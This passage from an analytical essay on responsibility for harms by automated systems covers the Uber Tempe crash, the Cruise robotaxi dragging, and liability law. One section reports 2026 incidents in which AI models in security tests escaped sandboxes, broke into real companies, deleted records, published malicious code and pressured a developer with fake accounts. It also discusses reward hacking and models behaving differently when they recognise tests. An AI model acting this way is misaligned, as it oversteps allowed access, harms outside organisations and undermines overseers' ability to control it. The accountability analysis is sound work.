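The recorded speeds are enough to work out whether the car could have stopped in time. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second. It covered about 50 metres before it hit her. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², and the braking could build up at no more than 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a stop would have gone as follows:

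1. The braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum.
2. In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s of speed and travels 19.9 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 ≈ 25.6 metres.
3. It then brakes from 15 m/s to a stop at 7 m/s², which takes 15² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.1 metres.

The total is about 42 metres, so the car could have stopped with 8 metres to spare. This leaves out any delay in the computer or the brakes, but the margin would cover about 0.4 seconds. The rule suppressing braking would not have applied, because it covered only situations that required the car to exceed these limits. An ordinary stop would have saved Herzberg if the software had predicted that she would keep walking.

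The last moment for such a stop was about 2.2 seconds before impact, a second before the software recognised the emergency. When it did, only 22 metres remained. If the car had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. The one-second delay in braking therefore mattered less than it sounds, provided that the limits stayed in place.

But Uber also chose the limits. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop from 43.2 mph. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

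### Decisions that left everything to the operator

Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines cannot be responsible for errors they could not predict. Some of what happened in Tempe fits his description. The NTSB notes that developers of automated driving systems rely on machine learning, and that everyone should expect errors during development. Probably nobody at Uber could have predicted that the software would classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again.

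However, Uber's engineers only needed to expect that classifications would sometimes change, and to decide what the software should do when that happened. People had chosen the rule that discarded the object's history, and they changed it after the crash. Uber then tested a later version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the company, this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and the later version contained other improvements, some of which the company had planned before the crash. The result still suggests that engineers could fix the problem.

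Pedestrians outside crosswalks were even easier to foresee. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing where they should not. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for such pedestrians, but it had not prepared its software for them.

Uber suppressed emergency braking because software under development sometimes detects hazards that are not there, and a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the people behind it. Another vehicle had rear-ended the test car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, though the NTSB does not say that sudden braking was the cause. The investigators accepted that a short delay before braking might be reasonable. They objected to combining it with a second rule, under which the car did not brake hard if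 doing so could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber both thought the two systems could not run together, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

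Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same type of car on a closed course with a moving dummy, and it either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority. The technical conflict was real, but the companies could have resolved it before testing on public roads.

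Each of these choices might have been reasonable if something else had protected pedestrians. A car that ignores some hazards to avoid false alarms can be safe if a person is watching, and so can a car without Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber relied on the same person to compensate for every one of these choices.

### One operator in place of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague in the car who would notice them using a phone.

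Uber could also monitor its operators through a driver-facing camera in every test car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at a recording of Vasquez before the crash. The company had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

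The division that ran the tests employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also had to act as safety manager. Uber had a policy of testing operators for drugs but never tested Vasquez, even after the crash. The investigators found no sign that she was impaired, so the lack of testing did not cause the crash, but it shows that the company did little to enforce its own rules.

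The 18 operators who used their phones are the most damaging evidence against Uber. Hawley had warned that people are very bad at supervising a machine that usually works, and psychologists had published many studies of automation complacency. Even without this research, Uber knew from its own cameras that some operators were not watching the road, though it had checked only a few. It then left one operator alone in each car and continued to rely on that operator in an emergency.

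### What the operator could have done

The case against Vasquez is also strong. Records from a streaming service show that her account played a television show continuously from 9.16 p.m. to 9.59 p.m., which covered the whole trip, including the crash at 9.58. The camera showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg one lap later. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

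She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. At her sentencing in 2023, her lawyers said she had been reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). Because she pleaded guilty, no trial settled which phone she was looking at. If it was the work phone, Uber may deserve more of the blame for how its employees used that program, but she still was not watching the road.

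An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB found that the street lighting was much better than video from the car suggests. The video makes the road look almost black and shows Herzberg only about two seconds before impact. Four nights after the crash, in the same conditions, a police officer in the car could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. This test was easier than the real task, because the officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew that someone would be there. The investigators allowed for the bend before the crash site and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

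Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which can explain why her attention drifted. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". But that does not excuse her for streaming a show, which she began doing before the car left Uber's garage and knew was against the rules. An operator can easily leave a phone switched off, whereas almost any crew in the Patriot case might have lost concentration.

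Herzberg's own conduct also contributed to the crash. She crossed outside a crosswalk at night, near signs telling pedestrians not to, and had a large amount of methamphetamine in her blood. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and a brick pattern on the median looked like a path to the place where she crossed. Arizona law required her to yield to traffic, but it also required drivers to take care to avoid hitting any pedestrian. Her mistake does not excuse Uber or Vasquez, because people often make it and both were supposed to be ready for it.

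### A cause is not a verdict

The NTSB concluded that the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed five contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
- Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired
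- insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department

The agency's own rules say that its investigations do not assign fault or blame, so its findings do not rank Vasquez first and Uber second in blame, though they are easy to read that way. Federal law also bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. Most of its recommendations were for regulators, and the one for Uber was to finish building a proper safety management system.

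Visual Expert, a website about human factors, argues that the agency contradicted itself by showing how much worse people perform when supervising a self-driving car than when driving an ordinary one, and then naming the supervisor as the cause. This is not strictly a contradiction, because Vasquez's inattention could have led directly to the crash even if Uber should have expected it. But the criticism has some merit, because the crash also would probably not have happened if Volvo's emergency braking had been on. Calling one of these the cause and the other a contributing factor depends on what the agency thinks people should normally be able to rely on, and Uber had good reason to know that it could not rely on an operator's attention.

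In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, refused to call the crash an accident because it was "predictable except for the exact time and place". Nobody could have predicted that the car would hit Herzberg at 9.58 that evening, but anyone who knew about the software's limits, the phones and the single operator could have foreseen that it might hit somebody. The same distinction between predicting a particular crash and foreseeing the risk of one weakens Matthias's argument.

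### Who faced the courts

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. Fortune (2018) noted that this spared the company a court case that might have set a precedent on liability for self-driving cars. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said in Stanford CIS's *Uber settles self-driving car crash case with victim's family* that he respected the family's privacy but wished the terms were public. The settlement may well have compensated the family, but it did not establish what Uber had done wrong.

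The criminal case took much longer. Tempe is in Maricopa County, but KQED reports that Yavapai County prosecutors took the case because of a potential conflict of interest. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, explained in a letter of 4 March 2019 that the Maricopa office had previously worked with Uber. She wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. That conclusion removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

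That recommendation was sensible because the video was misleading, but it concerned only the evidence against Vasquez. The letter does not show whether the prosecutors thought that Uber had behaved acceptably, that Arizona's criminal law did not cover its actions, or that they could not prove a case. Walker Smith said in Stanford CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* that the decision "doesn't exonerate Uber" or put its conduct beyond criticism.

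Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that road safety advocates disliked the charge because it held only Vasquez accountable, not her employer or the car's designers. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

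In court, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer said that a crash was "not a question of if but when" because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. Both were largely right. Vasquez neglected a simple and important duty, and Uber had designed its tests so that one person's neglect could kill someone.

### The moral crumple zone

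A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when some automated systems fail, the nearest human operator instead protects the technology's good reputation by absorbing the moral and legal blame, even if she had little control over what happened.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room did not directly display the water level they needed to know, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers mostly blamed human error. Elish finds the same pattern in the coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected,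 and two inexperienced pilots reacted wrongly. Many reports focused more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Elish notes that the cases became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, before anyone understands the causes.

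In her view, a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat because the system's design helps to create it. Regulators count an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can have malfunctioned. Uber's system fits this description well. It reported no faults during the trip and suppressed the brakes as its designers intended, so the operator was the only part that had obviously failed.

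Elish discusses the Tempe crash, though she wrote before prosecutors had charged anyone. She describes how television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down, and how coverage soon focused on Vasquez as the cause. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver could face charges. Investigators had not yet explained why the car failed to brake.

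But Vasquez is a poor example of an operator with little control. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 were trying to do their jobs with confusing information, whereas she had a clear view, a working brake pedal and between two and four seconds to react. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That would be a good defence for an operator who was watching and had only the alert to go on, because the alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact. Vasquez would have had more time to respond if she had been looking at the road.

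Elish's idea combines two complaints. The first is that people blame an operator for something she could not control. This does not clearly fit the case, because Vasquez could have prevented the crash and so deserved at least some of the blame. The second is that blaming the operator protects everyone else. This fits the outcome, since the courts punished Vasquez and nobody at Uber, but it is harder to show that blaming her protected the others. Polk ruled out charges against the company eighteen months before Maricopa County charged Vasquez, so the case against her cannot simply have replaced one against Uber. Having an obvious suspect may have made prosecutors less interested in the company from the start, but we cannot tell from Polk's letter, which gave no reasons.

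An operator can therefore be guilty and still serve as a moral crumple zone, if people treat her guilt as a complete explanation. In principle, her guilt should make no difference to anyone else's. If Zimmerman is right that a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it, Uber deserved the same blame whether or not Vasquez was watching television. Her responsibility would not grow if others escaped punishment either, so she deserved the same blame whether or not a court ever considered Uber's part.

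### Missing and unpursued responsibility

Vasquez was culpable, so the crash left no responsibility gap in the sense of a death that was nobody's fault. Uber was probably culpable too. It meets List's conditions for blaming an organisation, because it knew about the phones and the pedestrians, could have kept a second operator or fixed the conflict with Volvo's brakes, and was capable of recognising that strangers would bear the risk. People at Uber decided to remove the second operator and to test in the dark at 45 mph with the Volvo system off. The published findings do not show what each of them knew, so it is hard to say who was at fault, but nothing suggests that they all had an excuse.

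| Party | Failure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Did not watch the road | Guilty plea and three years' probation |
| Uber | Weak safeguards, and poor oversight of operators | Private settlement; Arizona suspended its tests; no criminal charge |
| Individual managers at Uber | Unclear, because the NTSB examined the company as a whole | No reported charges |
| Arizona | Allowed testing without reviewing the safety plans | A recommendation from the NTSB |

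We can learn little from the last column about who was responsible. Several parties seem to have met the conditions for responsibility, but prosecutors pursued only one. If Polk had a good legal reason not to charge Uber, there may be a gap in Arizona's criminal law, but a company can be morally at fault without committing a crime. Even on Da Silva's looser definition, there is probably not much of a shortfall. The punishment may be too small for one death, but the blame Uber and Vasquez together deserve does not seem to be.

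Moral accountability was weaker. Uber's chief executive expressed sympathy on Twitter the next day, and the company gave investigators its data and helped them reconstruct the crash. A year later Walker Smith was still asking Uber to apologise publicly and explain what had gone wrong. The family may have heard more in private, but nobody outside the settlement knows. The best explanation came from the NTSB, which can explain why the car did not stop but cannot speak for Uber about why it thought one operator was enough.

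The public learned far more about this death than about the Patriot shootings. The agency's public report includes the car's data, the number of operators caught with phones and the reasons for switching off Volvo's automatic braking. But Uber's managers never had to defend their decisions in open court. Arizona had not asked them to do so beforehand either, since it required no application to test a self-driving car with a person inside. The federal road safety agency invited companies to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them.

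Uber took its forward-looking responsibility seriously after the crash. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, then resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a 25 mph limit. Each car now had two operators, Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on, and a camera that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The company also created a safety department and hired experienced people to run it. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test but did not change its testing rules. When the NTSB published its findings twenty months after the crash, another company could still have tested its cars there the same way Uber had.

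## Incidents with learned behaviour and no human at the controls

Vasquez could probably have prevented the Tempe crash by watching the road, but nobody was in the driver's seat of the robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023. Nobody was approving each step when AI models broke into real companies' computers during security tests in 2026. These cases test Matthias's argument better than the earlier ones because he was writing about machines that learn their behaviour and act without anyone able to follow what they do.

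### A robotaxi that drove on

A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian after another car had struck her and thrown her into the robotaxi's lane. The other driver fled. Cruise called the robotaxi's collision with her unavoidable. The robotaxi had hit her head-on, but it classified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her with it. She was critically injured.

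The driver who fled was at fault for the first impact. If nobody ever finds that driver, the result is only what Veluwenkamp calls an epistemic gap. The dragging is a better candidate for a true gap. It passes Himmelreich's test, because a human who hit a woman and drove on without checking where she was would normally be at fault.

Anyone who builds cars can foresee that a person may be underneath one after a collision, even though nobody at Cruise could have predicted this sequence of events. The case also depends less on learned behaviour than it first seems to. A driverless car learns from data to recognise its surroundings, but engineers usually decide what it should do after a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a scrape with another car but dangerous after hitting a pedestrian. Cruise could have made the car stay still until it had located the person it had hit, without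 knowing how its software would misjudge a collision.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to such crashes. The recall shows that a remedy existed, but not that anyone was careless in not thinking of it sooner. Cruise may well have been negligent, but to blame a particular engineer we would need to know who chose the original response and what tests had shown about it.

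### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's conduct after the crash is easier to judge, because people decided what to tell the regulators. The company had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Electrek (2024) reports that Cruise said it tried to send regulators the whole video, but internet problems meant they received only part of it. Cruise's staff had relied on the video to reveal the dragging and did not mention it themselves. According to Fortune (2024), an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's officials had not intended to deceive anyone. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

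Quinn Emanuel worked for the companies it was investigating, and its finding about intent now looks generous. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The federal road safety agency had already fined it $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging.

On 24 October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permission to run driverless cars. The state's motor vehicle department said its main reasons were that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension therefore partly concerned the injury, whereas the two fines punished only the reporting. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the chief executive and other senior executives resigned. Cruise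 also laid off about a quarter of its workforce, according to Fortune (2024). Many of those employees presumably had nothing to do with the crash or the reports, so they lost their jobs without being to blame.

Cruise was punished for its false report, which would have been just as wrong if the dragging had been pure bad luck. The punishment therefore does not settle who, if anyone, was to blame for the injury, and no authority seems to have decided whether any individual was.

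The other three questions have clearer answers. Public accountability failed at first even though Cruise had the dragging on video, so the failure was not due to opaque software. Regulators and prosecutors later forced the company to account for what it had told them. The woman was owed an explanation of why the car moved, and the published findings provide one, though they came fairly late. Cruise acted on its duty to prevent another such injury by pausing its driverless service everywhere and recalling the cars.

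### Security tests that reached real companies

The AI models in the 2026 incidents had much more freedom than a robotaxi. They were language models that had access to a computer and could plan and carry out long series of actions. Before releasing such a model, a company may give it a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Testers want to know how dangerous the model could be, so they remove some of the safeguards used in the public version. The target is supposed to be fictional and cut off from the internet.

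In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three break-ins. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

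All four incidents happened in exercises built by the testing company Irregular. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems Claude could attack. In each run, the models worked for 10 to 34 hours without human input.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
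|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this incident in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and continued |
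| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Decided that it was in a replica of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |

Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests run by Irregular. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

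### How the companies divided the cause

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable. By September it had changed its mind about the cause and concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

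Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed other copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that the model was reckless in pursuing its task. But it also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended.

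Meta attributed more of the cause to Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes a spokesperson who blamed the model's internet access on "a misconfiguration by Irregular", whereas Anthropic had described the same kind of problem as a misunderstanding between itself and its partner. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta told Fortune it would publish a full retrospective, but Meta does not seem to have done so.

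Google's account was the most favourable to its model. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, as saying that Gemini thought the three websites were part of the test and stopped each time it realised it had accessed a real company. This is encouraging, but one good decision by a model is weak evidence that its training has made it safe. When Anthropic's researchers restarted the internal research model from points before it stopped, it usually continued the attack.

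Irregular said that the same issue had affected several AI companies, and that it had notified them all in late July and fixed every known problem on its side.

In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), several outside experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. One of them, Ram Varadarajan, said the vulnerability was the environment, not the model. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Osmonbekov that the AI companies should have anticipated such incidents and monitored their models in real time.

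Varadarajan's view does not fit a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so there was no misconfiguration to blame. Scientific American reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 122 runs of seven models, 17 of them by Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one sequence in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The developer refused, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

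The institute's test shows that Mythos 5 could behave badly without a configuration error. Irregular's tests show that such behaviour can reach outsiders when a barrier is missing. The open connection and the model's conduct both contributed to the incidents at Anthropic, much as Carol's software and Dan's tyres jointly caused the crash in fog. Kiener would conclude that the people behind each cause owe an answer.

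### Whether a misaligned model excuses its makers

Anthropic took on more responsibility when it stopped describing the incidents as mainly operational, because it then attributed part of the cause to a model it had built rather than to a test environment built by Irregular. This is so even though calling a model's conduct misaligned can sound like an accusation against the model. Sparrow thought that programmers might have an excuse when a machine chose something they had neither predicted nor encouraged. An AI company could offer the same excuse for a reckless model's conduct, but the company also trained the model.

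Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of the human decisions behind the training. Models learn partly by practising tasks that reward success, and they may learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as faulty. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings, which left faulty tasks in training for longer.

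Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to a greater degree than the company's publicly available models did. Anthropic suspects that faulty tasks contributed to the real incidents. If so, part of the responsibility traces back to decisions about how fast to produce the tasks and how carefully to check them.

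In September Anthropic reported that it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Its researchers found examples in training, but these did not become more common as training went on. Nobody can yet identify a decision that made Mythos 5 reason as it did, which is close to the situation Matthias described. The company can still be responsible for testing the model behind a single barrier, because that decision did not depend on explaining the model's reasoning.

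Even if the model understood what it was doing, as a defender of its makers might suggest, that would not excuse the makers. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was not real. A human who reasoned like this would be to blame, and some people may conclude that the model is more than a minimal agent. But suppose a company hires a burglar to break into a stage set, tells him that every house in the street is fake, and forgets that some are real. If he carries on after finding a family asleep upstairs, both he and the company are at fault. The company's fault is no smaller if the burglar is a machine that cannot deserve blame.

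### What the makers could foresee

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) notes that in dozens of AI breaches, humans set the objective and the AI agents improvised the means. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that Mythos 5 would publish that package, or that Opus 4.7 would choose that company. But the testers had told the models to break into computers and had meant to keep them off the internet, so they could have foreseen that a model with an open connection might break into the wrong computer.

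There had also been warnings. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed in April that an early version of Mythos had escaped from its test environment after researchers told it to try, and had emailed one of them. In May OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got around its restrictions to post test results on a public website. The January incident came before both disclosures, so nobody can be blamed for ignoring them in that case. But even in January, testers could have checked whether the connection was closed.

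Anthropic admits that it did not anticipate these incidents in its checks before release. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being a simulation or the real internet and had no solution within the permitted systems. This might excuse its failure to predict how the models would reason. It is a poor excuse for not checking the internet connection, since the company says that such checks and real-time monitoring could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. These harms were therefore not blameless like the deaths of the forty surrendering soldiers, because the makers of the weapons that killed them had no further precautions to take.

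### Who was at fault, and who has answered

The failure to check the connection looks like ordinary negligence, though the blame is hard to divide between Irregular and its customers. Irregular built the environments, but each AI company decided to run a dangerous model in them. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it usually reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. It acknowledges that its security work had overlooked third-party tests more than anything else. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July. Both companies seem partly at fault, and Meta and Google probably are too, although they have published much less.

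In July Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It thereby accepted forward-looking responsibility but did not admit fault. Anthropic was following the practice of blameless postmortems, in which engineers review a failure without blaming individuals so that people will speak openly about their mistakes. Like an accident board, such a review can explain what went wrong without settling who deserves blame.

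The victims depended on the companies to tell them that an incident had happened. When Anthropic first published its findings, it had reached two of the three affected organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It later notified everyone affected, and it has published a long analysis and the record of the Mythos 5 incident. Google also made sure its three victims knew, but the public first heard about the break-ins from The Wall Street Journal. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

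Public accountability is harder to find. The UK institute is a public body, but its account covers only its own test, not the ones at Irregular. The companies largely chose what to publish about those tests and when. A voluntary explanation can be honest and detailed, as Anthropic's seems to be, but the public cannot require a company to answer further questions.

Anthropic has acted on its duty to prevent more break-ins. It paused its outside security tests, built a monitor that blocks a model when it tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, and asked its partners to verify that each environment is sealed. It also recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it, as before, that it has no access. A model wrongly told that it has no access has reason to doubt evidence that it is online, while an instruction not to use the internet still applies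 if someone has left the connection open.

### Evidence written by the companies

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them, which hold the records and have reasons to present them favourably. Anthropic's change of mind is the best evidence of candour, since the July account was more favourable to its models. But the September account also supports coordinated limits on the pace of AI development, a policy Anthropic favours, so it is not entirely against the company's interests.

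Outside review has been limited so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's wider claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it removed nothing. In September, Anthropic announced a separate agreement under which METR is to investigate the four incidents with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff. METR does not seem to have published its findings yet.

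An independent investigation could help settle whether the makers have fixed the problem. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic attributes at least some of the difference to improved training. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests. If they behave better only because they recognise tests, they may be no safer when the target is real.

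## What the law can fill without finding fault

The companies whose computers the AI models broke into may care less about how the models reasoned than about who will pay for the damage. Courts can often decide this without deciding whether anyone was to blame, because legislators have several ways to make someone pay for a harm that was nobody's fault.

### Who pays for one crash

Suppose an automated lorry speeds up in fog and hits a pedestrian, whose injuries cost her £300,000 in lost wages and care. A haulage company owns the lorry and employs Dan to sit in the cab and watch the road. Another company made the lorry and its software. To win an ordinary negligence claim, the pedestrian has to prove that someone's carelessness caused her injury. If everyone took reasonable care, she bears the £300,000 herself.

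Under strict product liability, the manufacturer of a defective lorry must pay for the harm the defect causes, however careful the manufacturer was. But if someone runs in front of a lorry that brakes as hard as any lorry can, there is no defect and the manufacturer doesn't have to pay.

One reason for this rule is that a manufacturer can spread the cost. If it sells 1,000 lorries and expects five such crashes, it can cover the £1.5 million by adding £1,500 to the price of each lorry. Another reason is that the rule gives the manufacturer an incentive to look for precautions that a victim could never prove it should have taken. Fitting a £1,000 sensor to every lorry would cost £1 million but save £1.2 million if it prevented four of the five crashes. This partly answers the worry that companies will take less care when nobody can work out why a machine failed.

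Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If Dan was reading his phone, the haulage company owes the pedestrian £300,000 even if it chose and trained him well. But if he was watching and had one second to react, he did nothing wrong, so the company is not vicariously liable for his conduct. Nor is it vicariously liable for mistakes made by the lorry's software, because the software is not an employee.

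With compulsory insurance, the haulage company's insurer can pay the pedestrian and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. She is paid even if the haulage company has gone bankrupt.

Legislators can also change who has to prove what. Suppose an injured woman suspects the software, but an expert would charge £400,000 to examine it. Suing would cost more than she could win. If the court presumes a defect until the manufacturer disproves it, the manufacturer has to pay either for the examination or for her injury.

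| Rule | What the pedestrian must show | Who pays | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone's carelessness injured her | The careless person | That person |
| Strict product liability | A defect injured her | The manufacturer | Perhaps nobody |
| Vicarious liability | Dan's carelessness at work injured her | The haulage company | Dan |
| Compulsory insurance | The policy covers the crash | The insurer | Perhaps nobody |
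| Presumed defect | The conditions for the presumption hold | The manufacturer, unless it disproves the defect | Perhaps nobody |

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability for defective products to software. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. A lorry sold last year generally stays under the 1985 rules, even if it crashes next year.

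Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale, whereas Matthias thought that such learning could excuse the manufacturer. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the product was safe when sold if the defect came from software, or a missing safety update, that was still under the manufacturer's control.

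The pedestrian would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but with a good deal of help. If her claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- She shows that the lorry broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
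- She shows that an obvious malfunction injured her while people were using the lorry normally.

If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, she needs to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption, but it might have to commission the £400,000 examination itself to do so.

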